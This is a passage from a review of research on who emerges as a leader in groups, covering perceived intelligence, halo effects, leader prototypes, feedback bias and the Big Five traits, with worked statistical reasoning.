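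A correlation of about .30 means that an observer comparing two people will pick the more intelligent one around 60% of the time. That is enough to account for the whole correlation between tested intelligence and emergence as a leader. If intelligence affects who leads only by making people look intelligent, the correlation between test scores and emergence should be the correlation between test scores and looking intelligent (.30) times the correlation between looking intelligent and emergence (.60). The product is .18, close to the observed .19.

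Rubin, Bartels and Bommer (2002), in *Are leaders smarter or do they just seem that way?*, proposed much the same mechanism. They studied 347 business students who went through an assessment centre, a series of exercises that employers use to judge applicants, as part of a university course. In their model, individual differences affect who emerges as a leader through perceived intellectual competence, and this model fitted the data well. They concluded that being seen as intellectually competent "might be an important mechanism" for becoming a leader in a small group. But good fit cannot establish the direction of influence, and some of the students may have looked competent because they were leading.

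The same numbers also show how little of the .60 comes from accurate judgement. If observers' impressions were related to leadership only because they partly reflect real ability, perceived intelligence would correlate with emergence at about .30 × .19, or .06. One can also ask what would remain among people with identical test scores:

(.60 − .30 × .19) / √((1 − .30²) × (1 − .19²)) = .58

So perceived intelligence would predict emergence almost as well among people who all had an IQ of 110 as it does in general. These calculations combine figures from different sets of people, and observers may learn more about intelligence from a long problem-solving discussion than from a speed date. But even if observers' judgements correlated with test scores at .50, the correlation between perceived intelligence and emergence among people with the same test score would be about .59. Nearly all of the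 relationship between perceived intelligence and emergence must therefore come from something other than the accuracy of observers' impressions.

### One rater, two judgements

Part of it may come from how researchers collect the ratings. If the same person judges both intelligence and leadership, as the Reed College professors did, the same bias can affect both judgements.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that intelligence and leadership are unrelated, and that half the variance in each rating comes from how much the rater likes the person and half from things on which all raters agree. One rater's two judgements would then correlate at .50. Averaging the judgements of four raters whose likes and dislikes were independent would lower the correlation to .20. If some group members rated only intelligence and others rated only leadership, the correlation would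 be zero.

In practice it would not disappear entirely, because people tend to like the same people. Psychologists call it a halo effect when one attractive quality makes someone seem better in unrelated ways. In *Perceived Intelligence Is Associated with Measured Intelligence in Men but Not Women*, raters judged 80 faces. Perceived intelligence correlated with perceived attractiveness at .76 overall and .90 for the women's faces. The women's IQs had no detectable relationship with how intelligent they looked.

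The video study by Driebe and colleagues provides a better test, because one group of women judged the men's intelligence and another judged their attractiveness as partners. The second group was more attracted to men whom the first group thought more intelligent, but slightly less attracted to men with higher test scores. Impressions of intelligence evidently reflect some likeable quality that has little to do with ability and that different observers notice independently. Using separate raters for intelligence and leadership would therefore remove the effect of each rater's individual preferences, but not the effect of preferences that all raters share.

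Neither of those studies measured leadership, so they show that halo effects influence perceived intelligence but not how much they add to the .60. Leadership could also create a halo. Someone who has just watched a woman take charge of a discussion may reasonably infer that she is bright and rate her accordingly, even if nobody had thought about her intelligence when they began to follow her. This inference cannot be the only source of such impressions, because observers detected some intelligence in the videos and speed dates, where there was no group to lead, but it may be a large one in group discussions. Researchers could measure it by collecting impressions of intelligence before the group starts work and again afterwards, then checking how much better the later impressions predict who emerges as leader.

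### Seeming clever

Some people may also gain followers because they are good at looking intelligent. This is possible because observers rely partly on misleading signs. Driebe and colleagues cite research from 2001 in which fluent speakers seemed more intelligent but did not score higher on tests. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a study in which glasses misled strangers who judged intelligence from profile photographs.

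Other supposed signs of intelligence are partly accurate. In *Who's smart?* (2001), Murphy, Hall and Smith Lebeau asked 211 students how a highly intelligent person behaves, and the students expected a steady gaze and talking with the hands. In *Appearing smart* (2007), Nora Murphy tested what happens when people put on such behaviour. According to Fox News' *Trying to fake intelligence doesn't work, research says*, she told some participants to try to appear intelligent while being filmed in discussion with a partner. All the participants took an IQ test, and other people watched the recordings and estimated their intelligence.

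Looking at the partner while speaking was the most useful behaviour for seeming intelligent. According to the passage of the study quoted in Dean's *How To Look More Intelligent Using Only Your Eyes*, it correlated with IQ, participants could do it deliberately, and it raised observers' ratings of their intelligence. Talking for longer and looking self-assured also helped. People who lead a discussion do both anyway, which makes it even harder to tell whether they lead because they seem clever or the reverse.

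But observers also estimated IQ more accurately for participants who were trying to look intelligent than for those who had no instructions. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How to Look Smarter* (2015), people who tried to impress risked exposing what they didn't know, and their efforts made other signs of low intelligence more noticeable. This is evidence against the idea that anyone can talk their way to a reputation for brilliance. It is weaker evidence about people who have practised for years in meetings and interviews, since Murphy's participants had only just been told to look intelligent.

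Research on self-monitoring, the habit of watching how one comes across and adjusting to the audience, is relevant to those more practised people. Rubin and colleagues started from earlier findings that both intelligence and self-monitoring predict who emerges as a leader. *Do Chameleons Lead Better?* has since confirmed the finding for self-monitoring across 55 samples and 9,029 people. High self-monitors may well be better at seeming intelligent, but they may also be better at seeming friendly, confident or loyal, depending on what the group prefers.

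## What people expect a leader to be like

People have an idea of what leaders are like before they meet a particular one. In 1975, the psychologists Eden and Leviatan asked students to rate leadership behaviour in a hypothetical situation, and the answers fell into the same four factors that earlier studies had found. The students had no real leader to rate, so the pattern must have come from their own assumptions. Such assumptions make up an implicit leadership theory, and the attributes a person expects a leader to have make up that person's leader prototype.

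### Matching people to the prototype

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed that people sort things into categories by how much they resemble a typical member, rather than by a definition. Most people recognise a robin as a bird faster than they do a penguin, although both meet the definition. Robert Lord and his colleagues applied the idea to leadership. Observers compare what someone says and does with their prototype, or idea of a typical leader, and treat the person as a leader if the match is good enough. According to Ho (2012), in *Implicit Leadership Theories*, they then also let that person influence their behaviour and attitudes. Emery, Calvard and Pierce (2013), in *Leadership as an emergent group process*, say that the closer the match, the more strongly observers see the person as a leader.

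People have prototypes of leaders at several levels of detail. The broadest separates leaders from everyone else, while narrower ones describe political or educational leaders, or even liberal or conservative politicians. Someone who looks like a leader in a school may therefore not look like one in an army.

*A test of leadership categorization theory* (Lord, Foti and De Vader, 1984) investigated what people's prototypes of leaders contain. One group of participants wrote down the attributes of 11 kinds of leader, including business and sports leaders. The researchers kept 59 attributes, and a second group rated how typical each one was of a leader. Intelligence was the attribute common to the most kinds of leader. Dedication, decisiveness and skill with words were also prominent.

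*Is it normal to lead?* (2024) wrongly cites this study as showing that intelligence was the strongest predictor of leadership among the 59 attributes. The participants described what they thought leaders were like, and the study did not measure who led.

An attribute that most leaders share may do little to distinguish them from other people. Suppose an observer believes that 90% of leaders and 50% of other people are intelligent, and that 80% of leaders and 20% of other people are decisive. In a crowd with equal numbers of leaders and non-leaders, someone who seems intelligent would have a 64% chance of being a leader, and someone who seems decisive would have an 80% chance. Decisiveness would be the better sign of a leader, even though the observer believes more leaders are intelligent than decisive.

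Lord and his colleagues also tested how people use the prototype. Participants pressed one of five keys to show how well each of 25 two-word descriptions of behaviour fitted their image of a leader. They responded faster to the more typical behaviours, which suggests that these come to mind more easily. In another experiment, participants read one of several descriptions of a fictional manager, which varied in how typical of a leader the manager's behaviour was. The version they read affected how much of a leader the manager seemed, what behaviour they expected, and how far they held the manager responsible for what happened. This is good evidence for matching, because the researchers controlled the behaviour. But a written description gives readers the relevant behaviour, whereas people in a real group have to notice it for themselves.

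Ho's own results are less favourable to the theory. Ho measured people's prototypes with a questionnaire and with a rapid task, in which they had to respond to words that belonged to a category and ignore the rest. Intelligence was part of the prototype whether Ho scored the task by accuracy or by speed. If people automatically compare leaders with a private prototype, those with different prototypes should rate leaders differently. Some of the questionnaire's traits did affect how people rated leaders, but when Ho analysed the traits in the rapid task one at a time, all but one were unrelated to the ratings. An analysis that grouped people by their whole profile of expectations gave different results, so the question remains open.

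### Which expectations people share

Later researchers shortened the list of attributes. In 1994, Offermann, Kennedy and Wirtz asked people to name the characteristics of a leader, without defining the word. The researchers reduced the answers to 41 traits in eight groups: sensitivity, dedication, charisma, intelligence, attractiveness, strength, tyranny and masculinity. People expected leaders to have the first six, but saw tyranny and masculinity as unrelated or contrary to leadership. The same eight groups appeared among men and women, and among students and workers.

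Ten years later, Epitropaki and Martin, in *Implicit leadership theories in applied settings*, tested the list on samples of 500 and 439 people in organisations. They arrived at six groups: sensitivity, intelligence, dedication, dynamism, tyranny and masculinity. These expectations were stable over time and similar among employees of different ages and ranks.

The traits people list on a questionnaire may not be the ones they use to judge someone. Participants in these studies did not say they expected leaders to be masculine, yet in the 1986 meta-analysis masculinity was one of the stronger correlates of being seen as a leader. *Predictors of leadership* (Antonakis, 2009) cites research showing that people usually think of leadership in terms of stereotypically male characteristics, which makes it harder for women to emerge as leaders. Some participants may not want to admit to such expectations,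 and others may be unaware of them. Ho developed the rapid task partly to get round this problem. When Ho scored it by speed, the traits that mattered for identifying leaders included tyranny as well as dedication, intelligence and charisma.

The largest study of expectations is GLOBE (Global Leadership and Organizational Behavior Effectiveness), which extended the idea of a prototype from individuals to whole societies. Its researchers gave people in 58 cultures a questionnaire with 112 attributes and behaviours, and averaged the answers within each country. According to Ho, people everywhere tended to think that vision, integrity and the ability to inspire others and build a team made leaders more effective. They also agreed that being self-centred or malevolent made leaders less effective. Ho considers attributes related to independence and concern for status more culture-specific.

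People in different cultures can agree that a leader should have an attribute but look for different behaviour as a sign of it. *Leadership Across Cultures* (2002) notes that leaders may express the universal attributes differently in each culture. For example, a rousing speech might convey vision in one country and seem like empty boasting in another. The GLOBE averages also describe what people say they value, not whom they would follow. According to GLOBE, researchers have since finished collecting data in 143 countries for a new round. One aim, according to *GLOBE 2020*, is to find out whether globalisation is making expectations of leaders more alike.

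### Inferring leadership from results

When a group has done well, people also assume that someone must have led it well. Moody (2005), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Performance-Cue Bias*, describes an experiment that Barry Staw published in 1975. Sixty students worked in groups on a financial puzzle for half an hour. Staw then told some groups that they had "done quite well" and others that they had "not done too well", regardless of their actual results. Students who were told that their group had done well rated themselves and their group more highly. Another 60 students, who had only heard and read a description of a group at work, responded in much the same way when told that it had succeeded or failed.

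Staw's experiment shows how questionnaires can mislead. If members infer good teamwork from their group's success, successful groups will report better teamwork, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that teamwork had made them successful.

Moody pooled 43 samples from experiments of this kind, with 4,013 participants. Ratings were .65 of a standard deviation higher after good feedback than after bad feedback. For ratings of leaders, the difference was .52. If one person rated a leader after hearing that the group had succeeded, and another after hearing that it had failed, the first rating would be higher about 64% of the time. A difference of .52 is equivalent to a correlation of about .25, the same as the corrected correlation between tested intelligence and emergence. The comparison is loose, because the experimenters decided how sharply to contrast success and failure. Still, brief,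 invented feedback can affect a leader's rating as much as intelligence seems to affect who emerges as a leader.

Feedback biased general evaluations by .98 of a standard deviation and reports of specific behaviour by .52. Some raters reported behaviour that had never occurred, and the feedback biased these false reports too. Feedback had at least as much effect when raters received it after watching the group (.77) as when they received it beforehand (.55). Later feedback cannot change what raters notice, so it must change what they remember or how they judge it.

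All the experiments were laboratory studies of undergraduates, who usually judged strangers. Employees who have watched a manager for years have much more evidence, so one bad result might influence them less. Moody also describes a remedy that worked fairly well. When researchers asked raters to report only behaviour they could vividly recall, some of the ratings showed no bias.

In Weber, Camerer and colleagues (2001), in *The Illusion of Leadership*, the groups' results were real, but they depended mainly on the size of the group. Participants played a game in which each person's payoff depended on their own choice and on the choices of others. Weber (2015), in *The Economics of Effective Leadership*, explains the game with an example in which workers choose how much effort to make, from 0 to 100%. The payoffs in the example follow the formula

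payoff = 100 + 2 × lowest effort in the group − own effort

If everyone makes full effort, each person gets 200. A person who makes full effort while someone else does nothing gets zero, and a person who does nothing always gets 100.

The game is much harder for large groups. Suppose each of the other players has a 90% chance of making full effort and otherwise does nothing. In a pair, full effort pays 180 on average, so it is worth the risk. In a group of ten, there is only a 39% chance that all nine others make full effort, so full effort pays about 77 on average, and a sensible player would do nothing and take the 100.

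After two or three rounds, the researchers picked one participant at random as leader and had that person urge the others to choose the best action. As the researchers had predicted, small groups succeeded and large groups failed, but the participants attributed the difference to the leaders' effectiveness. Because the leaders were picked at random, the small groups were unlikely to have had better ones, so the participants were crediting and blaming leaders for the effects of group size.

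When people judge leadership by a group's results, this probably matters more for keeping a reputation as a leader than for gaining one, since the results come later. But it can also affect studies of who emerges as a leader, because members who rate one another after a discussion may already have some idea of how well the group did.

### Traits that matter and traits that seem to matter

Antonakis distinguishes two ways a trait can affect leadership. In what he calls the actuality route, a trait improves a person's technical or social skills, which make the person a better leader. In the ascription route, observers believe that a trait goes with good leadership, so they accept someone who has it as a leader whether or not the belief is true. Such a leader may still do well, either because they also have useful traits that nobody selected for, or because other people's confidence makes the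 leader more confident and influential. If the organisation then succeeds, observers credit the leader with whatever traits they think lead to success.

Antonakis gives age as an example. People reasonably assume that older candidates have more experience, but they also assume that experience makes people better leaders. He cites research in which neither age nor experience was related to leadership ability, and notes that the median age in a sample of more than 10,000 chief executives was 57. That figure is only weak evidence of a mistaken preference for older leaders, because it can take decades to reach the top of a large company. Physical appearance may have a similar influence. Height correlates with emerging as a leader at .24, and strangers shown photographs of two candidates for Congress picked the winner as the more competent about 70% of the time.

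A trait may also make people better leaders without helping them become leaders. Antonakis thinks intelligence is such a trait among American presidents. Estimates of their intelligence correlate at .55 with ratings of their greatness. If voters had selected strongly for intelligence, presidents would differ little in it, and this range restriction would have weakened the correlation. If intelligence varied half as much among presidents as in the general population, the formula given earlier would turn .55 into a population correlation of .80, which is implausibly high.

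The .55 is the weak point in this argument. Most presidents never took an intelligence test, so researchers have to estimate their intelligence from the historical record. People who know that a president succeeded may think he was more intelligent because of it, a bias that Antonakis himself describes.

### Why test scores predict emergence so weakly

Even if nearly everyone expects leaders to be intelligent, groups do not reliably pick their most intelligent members. The raw correlation between intelligence test scores and leader emergence is only .19, compared with .60 for perceived intelligence.

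The theory is consistent with a low correlation between test scores and leadership, because people also expect other qualities in leaders. Suppose that observers gave equal weight to the six desirable attributes on the 1994 list, and that these were unrelated to one another. Intelligence would then correlate with leadership at only 1/√6, or .41, even if everyone judged it perfectly. Observers' judgements of intelligence correlate with test scores at about .30, which would reduce the figure to .12. The observed correlation is a little higher, at .19. Observers may give intelligence more than equal weight, or it may help people display other qualities that groups want.

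The low accuracy of these judgements is therefore a large part of the answer. Paunova (2015), in *The Emergence of Individual and Collective Leadership in Task Groups*, says that groups often treat someone as a leader before anyone has had time to demonstrate competence. She describes a simulation of thousands of small groups whose members first gained status through chance or superficial characteristics. Over the next 19 rounds they gained it only through competence, but the effect of the first judgement never disappeared. This result depends on the rules the simulation's designers chose, although Paunova adds that studies of real groups have also found lasting effects of judgements made within seconds. If she is right, a longer discussion would do little to help the most able member emerge as leader.

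Intelligence is hard to see, but observers probably also rely on the same misleading signs of it, such as fluency and confidence. Otherwise, they would seldom agree on a leader whom they all wrongly thought clever. *Is it normal to lead?* cites research suggesting that people assume those who talk more in a group know more about the task. A confident, fluent speaker can therefore match the prototype better than a more intelligent but hesitant person.

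Antonakis suggests another possibility, that people do not much want very intelligent leaders. He speculates that voters may think such candidates are out of touch with ordinary people. This fits the social identity theory of leadership, in which groups prefer leaders who represent what the members have in common.

*Is it normal to lead?* tested both ideas among 308 members of American student fraternities and sororities. Members whose peers rated them as exceptional or original had somewhat more influence (a correlation of .19), while those rated as strange had somewhat less (−.14). Groups may therefore want a leader who stands out without seeming odd. But the correlations are small and the study did not test anyone's intelligence, so there is much less evidence for this explanation than for the one that ability is hard to judge.

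Researchers could compare the explanations by telling some groups their members' test scores before a discussion. If groups overlook able people because ability is hard to see, the highest scorers should emerge as leaders more often in the groups that know the scores. If groups are wary of very intelligent leaders, sharing the scores should help the highest scorers less, and might even reduce their chances.

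## Extraversion, conscientiousness and the other broad traits

Apart from intelligence, most of the attributes people expect of a leader, such as dedication, dynamism and sensitivity, are personality traits. *Personality and Leadership* (Judge, Bono and colleagues, 2002) pooled the evidence on whether people with such traits actually lead. Extraversion and conscientiousness were the best predictors of who emerges as a leader, each with a corrected correlation of .33.

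### Five traits in place of seventy-nine

Early leadership studies measured so many different traits (Bird listed 79) that earlier reviewers had few results to pool for any one of them. Judge, Bono and colleagues sorted the traits in the older studies into the Big Five, so that scales with different names could count towards one estimate for extraversion. This gave them 222 correlations from 73 samples, about three per sample.

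To measure emergence, they accepted other people's judgements of who led and the high-school positions that Arvey and colleagues later questioned. To measure effectiveness, they used judgements of how well someone led. They left out salary and career success, which are poor measures of leadership because a well-paid surgeon may lead nobody. They also left out people's reports of their own leadership, since people who flatter themselves about their personality will probably do the same about their leadership.

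| Trait | Corrected correlation with emergence | Corrected correlation with effectiveness | Chance that the person higher on the trait also ranks higher on emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .33 | .24 | 61% |
| Conscientiousness | .33 | .16 | 61% |
| Openness | .24 | .24 | 58% |
| Neuroticism | −.24 | −.22 | 42% |
| Agreeableness | .05 | .21 | 52% |

The 222 correlations are spread over ten estimates, an average of about 22 samples each. The gap of .02 between emergence and effectiveness for neuroticism is therefore too small to interpret. The gaps of .17 for conscientiousness and .16 for agreeableness are harder to attribute to chance.

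For every trait except agreeableness, more than 90% of the individual correlations with leadership had the same sign. Earlier counts of statistically significant results had made such evidence look much less consistent.

The team also calculated how well all five traits together predict emergence. The result was a multiple correlation of .53, which is the correlation between emergence and the best weighted sum of the five trait scores. If the traits were unrelated to one another, the multiple correlation would be the square root of the sum of the squared correlations:

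√(.33² + .33² + .24² + .24² + .05²) = .58

The actual figure is lower because the traits overlap. Extraverted people tend to be less neurotic, for instance, so adding up the separate effects of the two traits would count some of the same advantage twice. With a correlation of .53, the person with the more leaderlike personality would rank higher in 68% of pairs, compared with 61% for extraversion alone.

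A multiple correlation of .53 corresponds to 28% of the variance in who emerges as leader. Kenny and Zaccaro estimated that stable characteristics of the person explain 49% to 82% of the variance, so the Big Five would account for roughly a third to three-fifths of that stable part. This range overstates personality's share, because the .53 comes from correlations corrected for measurement error, while Kenny and Zaccaro's estimates include the error in the ratings. A questionnaire given to a real group would predict its choice of leader less accurately than .53 implies. The results for personality and intelligence can be compared only if the two meta-analyses correct for the same things.

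### Students, managers and officers

Extraversion predicted leadership best among students, with a corrected correlation of .40, compared with .25 in business and .16 in government and the military. At these correlations, the more extraverted of two people would rank higher in leadership 63% of the time among students and 55% of the time in government and the military.

Judge, Bono and colleagues thought that the looser structure of student groups might explain this. Nobody in a seminar has a rank or a budget, so a lively person can quickly take over, whereas a captain runs the briefing even if he is quiet. They also suggested that raters' stereotypes might be responsible. Students who met an hour ago know little about one another and may rely on their idea of what a leader is like, while an officer's colleagues have watched him work.

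The outcome measured probably differs between settings as well. Studies of students often measure who emerges as leader in a short discussion, while studies of managers and officers are more likely to measure how well someone leads. Extraversion predicts effectiveness (.24) less well than emergence (.33), so a different mix of outcomes would lower the figures for business and the military even if extraversion worked identically everywhere, though it could hardly lower them from .40 to .16.

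Researchers would need to vary structure and acquaintance separately to tell the two explanations apart. The online experiment by Härtel and colleagues comes fairly close to doing half of this, because the group members had just met but the role of leader was fixed. Each participant led one round of a survival exercise, in which the group imagined a disaster such as a crash on the moon and ranked 15 items by usefulness. The leader shared a screen, guided the discussion and submitted the ranking. Nobody had to compete for the position, yet extraversion correlated at .23 with emergence, which members rated with items such as how well they could imagine the person as a leader. Extraverts evidently have some advantage besides being quick to take the lead when nobody else has.

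In groups without a formal leader, extraversion can still matter once members know each other well. Emery and colleagues followed 41 students who worked together intensively during three months abroad, and asked them at three points who was leading. Students who scored higher on extraversion, openness or conscientiousness were more likely to be named as leaders. However, a sample of 41 students from a single programme is too small to show whether extraversion matters less at this stage than when a group first meets.

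### From trait to behaviour

A personality trait can affect who leads only if it changes what a person does and other people notice. Javalagi and colleagues, who extended the 2002 meta-analysis with a much larger, multinational set of studies, proposed that personality affects leadership through two kinds of leader behaviour. Initiating structure means organising the work, for example by setting goals and deciding who does what, and consideration means showing concern and respect for the people doing it. Their results confirmed that extraversion works through both, agreeableness through consideration, and conscientiousness and openness through initiating structure.

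Researchers usually measure these behaviours by asking followers to describe their leader. These descriptions are open to the bias Moody documented, in which people report good leadership because they know things went well. Härtel and colleagues complain that measures of actual behaviour are "almost completely absent" from leadership research. In their study, six trained raters who did not know its purpose watched the recordings and coded what each leader did.

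**Extraversion.** More extraverted leaders behaved in a more task-focused way, directing the group to its goals, imposing a structure and keeping things moving (.20). Group members saw task-focused leaders as more assertive (.56) and gave assertive leaders higher ratings for emergence (.80). Multiplying the strengths of these three links gives an indirect effect of .09, well under half of the .23 that needs explaining. Some of the remainder probably reflects emotional stability, which tends to accompany extraversion, and some probably reflects things the raters didn't code, such as how much extraverts talk.

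The last of the three links is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Impressions of assertiveness correlated with emergence ratings at .87, but the same group members gave both ratings, one straight after the other, and with a correlation that high they can hardly have been making separate judgements. Assertiveness is also part of extraversion, and psychologists often call it dominance. The raters' coding of the videos does show that extraverts organise a group more, at least a little.

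Groups with more extraverted leaders did no better when the researchers compared each group's ranking with an expert's. Groups whose leaders looked more assertive produced slightly worse rankings, as did groups whose leaders had higher ratings for emergence. Both traits correlated .13 with the group's error. A survival exercise on a video call is a narrow test of performance, but the result doesn't support the idea that groups favour extraverts because extraverts get better results.

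**Emotional stability.** In an imaginary crisis on the moon, emotionally stable participants behaved more calmly, and others saw calm behaviour as calm. Looking calm was related to ratings of effectiveness but had no detectable relationship with emergence. Emotional stability still correlated with emergence at .16. Stable people were more task-focused and seemed more assertive, so they apparently became leaders for much the same reasons as extraverts.

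Emotional stability may predict leader emergence partly because it overlaps with extraversion, with which it correlated at .35 in this sample. Among equally extraverted people, emotional stability would have correlated with emergence at only about .09, while extraversion would still have correlated at .19 among equally stable people. The −.24 correlation for neuroticism in the 2002 table may be inflated in the same way.

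Conscientiousness has a correlation of .33 with leader emergence, as high as extraversion's. This is surprising if emergence depends on first impressions. A group has good reason to want an organised and dependable member in charge, but it is less clear how strangers would recognise one. Härtel and colleagues left conscientiousness and openness out of their study because earlier research had found that both barely show when people interact in groups.

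Conscientiousness may matter more once group members have had time to observe one another. Emery's students had three months to find out who turned up prepared, and high school classmates have years to learn whom they can trust to run the yearbook. If conscientious people emerge as leaders because others have seen them do the work, the correlation between conscientiousness and leadership should be weak in a new group's first meeting and rise over the following weeks.

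Conscientiousness correlates .16 with leader effectiveness, about half its correlation of .33 with becoming a leader. Range restriction could explain part of the drop, since leaders may vary less in conscientiousness if conscientious people are more likely to become leaders. But it can't explain all of it, because the standard deviation of conscientiousness among leaders would have to be less than half of what it is in the population. A more likely reason is that dependability helps a person get the job but is only one of many things the job requires, such as settling disputes.

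**Openness.** Openness predicts emergence and effectiveness equally well, at .24. Javalagi and colleagues found that initiating structure mediates the effect. Having more ideas may still help open people lead, provided that they turn those ideas into a plan for the group. There is less research on how openness helps than on any of the other four traits, and the experiment with coded recordings left it out.

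**Agreeableness.** Kind and cooperative people are hardly more likely than others to emerge as leaders (.05), though they are somewhat more likely to lead well (.21). Javalagi and colleagues drew on socioanalytic theory, which holds that people in groups want both to get along with others and to get ahead of them. Becoming a leader mostly requires getting ahead, but once someone has the position, getting along also helps because the members' satisfaction counts too.

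The online experiment gives a more precise reason why agreeableness matters so little at first. Seeming trustworthy correlated at .42 with emergence and .62 with effectiveness, but agreeable people seemed only slightly more trustworthy than others (.11). As a result, agreeableness itself was almost unrelated to either outcome (.01 and .04). Its indirect effect through considerate behaviour and trustworthiness was statistically larger for effectiveness (.022) than for emergence (.010), but the difference is too small for a group to notice. Fifteen minutes on a video call may be too short to find out who is kind. That would also explain why the 2002 correlation with effectiveness is so much higher, if the people judging those leaders had usually known them for longer.

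### Culture and honesty

Javalagi and colleagues found that the Big Five traits in general, and extraversion and agreeableness in particular, predict leader effectiveness more strongly in collectivist societies, which value interdependence with one's group, than elsewhere. They suggest this is because such societies have a greater need for social coordination, and a sociable, warm leader is good at coordinating people.

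This compares studies from different countries, which may also have differed in the jobs they covered and the kind of raters they used. It also concerns effectiveness, so it does not show whether an extravert in Seoul is more likely to become a leader than one in Chicago.

Javalagi and colleagues also studied honesty-humility, the sixth trait in HEXACO, a rival model to the Big Five. People high in honesty-humility are sincere, fair and modest, and have little interest in using others for gain. The trait predicted leaders' effectiveness even after accounting for the Big Five.

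Ponce de Leon and Bailey (2025) report in *The preeminence of communality in the leadership preferences of followers* that popular accounts of leadership stress assertiveness, ambition and confidence, but followers who evaluate leaders especially value traits such as honesty and open-mindedness. This seems to conflict with the finding that assertive people get the highest ratings for emergence. The two findings could both be true if people notice assertiveness within minutes but need months to judge honesty. Modest people may also never put themselves forward. By contrast, narcissists tended to emerge as leaders in the meta-analysis *Narcissism and Leadership* (2015), which their extraversion could explain. Other people did not rate them as more effective, however.

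### Extraversion is not communication skill

Mitchell, Lemoine and Lee (2022), in *Inclined but Less Skilled?*, point out that enjoying conversation differs from being good at it. Psychologists have often assumed that extraverts emerge as leaders because they communicate well, but extraversion questionnaires measure whether people are talkative and outgoing, not whether others can follow what they say. An engineer who talks happily through a whole meeting may leave everyone confused, while a colleague who speaks only twice makes the problem clear.

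Mitchell and colleagues tested the distinction in two studies at assessment centres, where people do exercises while others evaluate them. They proposed that communication skill has its own effect on emergence and may also determine when extraversion helps. In line with the social identity theory of leadership, they also expected a team's overall extraversion to affect how much a member's extraversion and communication skill count in choosing a leader.

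The results broadly supported this model. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the effects of extraversion may depend on circumstances much more than researchers had thought, and that communication skill may be the more promising explanation. However, people at an assessment centre know they are being judged, so quiet people may make a special effort to speak up, which could weaken the effect of extraversion compared with an ordinary meeting.

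Their findings are consistent with the pooled correlation of .33, which may average over differences between teams as wide as those between students, managers and officers, but they affect how to interpret it. A company that hired extraverts hoping to get leaders would partly be using extraversion as a proxy for a skill it could test directly.

### Followers who leave

Most studies of leader emergence end soon after a leader has emerged. In *Revisiting Extraversion and Leadership Emergence* (2022), Landis, Jachimowicz and colleagues recorded who saw whom as a leader, and later checked again. For each person, they counted how many others had begun to see that person as a leader, how many still did, and how many had stopped.

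Extraverts gained and kept more followers, but they also lost more, and not just because they had more to begin with. This pattern appeared first among 545 people and again among 764 members of an organisation, where the researchers controlled for formal rank, network size, self-monitoring and narcissism.

In a hypothetical workplace, 12 colleagues regard an extraverted manager as a leader, and six regard a quieter manager as one. A year later, the extravert has lost four of those followers and gained six new ones, for a total of 14. The quieter manager has lost one and gained two, for a total of seven. Both totals have grown by a sixth, and a survey at either date would show the extravert well ahead. Researchers would have to compare the names to see that the extravert had lost a third of the original followers.

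Landis and colleagues conclude that extraverts last as leaders but end up leading different people. New followers replace the ones who leave, so the correlation between extraversion and leader emergence does not simply wear off with time. This turnover may still limit what a leader can get done, even if the number of followers holds steady. A three-year project needs people who stay, and colleagues who have changed their minds about someone may resist where a stranger would be neutral. The study measured perceptions, so it can't show whether those who left became opponents. In a summary of the research, Landis and colleagues advise introverts to concentrate on a few key supporters rather than try to build a large, constantly changing following.

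### Whether leading changes personality

If leading made people more extraverted or conscientious, that would also explain at least part of the correlations. A new manager has to plan other people's weeks as well as her own, and after a year she might answer a personality questionnaire differently.

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Can becoming a leader change your personality?*, measured employees' personalities three times in each of two studies, during which some employees were promoted to leadership roles. People who get promoted already differ from those who don't, so simply comparing the two groups would have been misleading. The researchers instead used propensity score matching, which meant estimating each person's likelihood of promotion from their earlier characteristics and comparing promoted employees with others who had been about equally likely to be promoted.

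After their promotion, the new leaders became slightly more conscientious than the people they were matched with. Greater demands at work appeared to explain the change. Their emotional stability did not change significantly. Matching balances only the characteristics researchers measured, so ambition that the questionnaires missed might have led to both the promotion and the change.

In *Longitudinal bidirectional associations between personality and becoming a leader*, Asselmann, Holst and Specht (2023) used a long-running German household survey to compare 2,683 people who became leaders with 33,663 who did not. The data came from both before and after the promotion. The article *Two Personality Traits Predict Future Leaders* reports that the future leaders were already more extraverted, open, emotionally stable and conscientious than other people. As the new position approached, they,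 especially the men, became even more extraverted and open, and more willing to take risks. After the promotion, they became less extraverted and less conscientious.

The fall in conscientiousness contradicts the rise that Li and colleagues found. The two studies used different comparison groups and may have counted different kinds of job as leadership, and there is no obvious way to decide between them. Perhaps a new post makes some people more careful and leaves others too busy to be careful. Neither study suggests that promotion turns people into extraverts.

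In the German study, extraversion rose before the promotion, perhaps because candidates were already taking on a leader's duties or trying to look the part. According to Adlershof's *Zur Führung wird man nicht geboren* ("People are not born to lead"), a German press text on the study, these traits later returned to their starting level, while self-esteem rose in the long term. A survey taken around the time of a promotion will therefore exaggerate how extraverted leaders are in the long run. Future leaders already stood out in the years before they took up the position, so the press text's conclusion that leaders grow into their role is only partly right. The study also surveyed adults, so it cannot show which traits they were born with.

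The changes are also too small to explain the correlations. If half the people in a sample were leaders, and leading raised conscientiousness by 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a small effect, the correlation would be about .10. If leaders and non-leaders had not differed beforehand, a correlation of .33 would require an increase of about 0.7 standard deviations.

All this research on personality change concerns people in formal positions, who can lead for years. In a laboratory study such as the one by Härtel and colleagues, participants fill in the personality questionnaire before they meet their group, so leading that group cannot have affected their answers. Earlier experience of leading still could have affected them. For example, running a school debating society may have made a student more outgoing, and the same experience may lead her to take charge of a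 group of strangers.

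## Dominance and the appearance of competence

People can score high on extraversion because they enjoy company or because they like to be in charge. Psychologists call the second tendency trait dominance, a lasting inclination to assert oneself and take control of a group. In their 2002 meta-analysis, Judge, Bono and colleagues found a corrected correlation of .37 between dominance and leadership, higher than either of their figures for extraversion as a whole.

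### What dominance scales measure

*Whither dominance?* describes dominant people as assertive, forceful and outspoken. Questionnaires also ask whether someone wants control over others, or wants leadership, influence and attention. Many scales named "dominance", "leadership" and "assertiveness" measure the same thing. This makes the correlation with leadership a little circular. If people who say they like to lead later become leaders, the finding is partly that people who want the job tend to get it.

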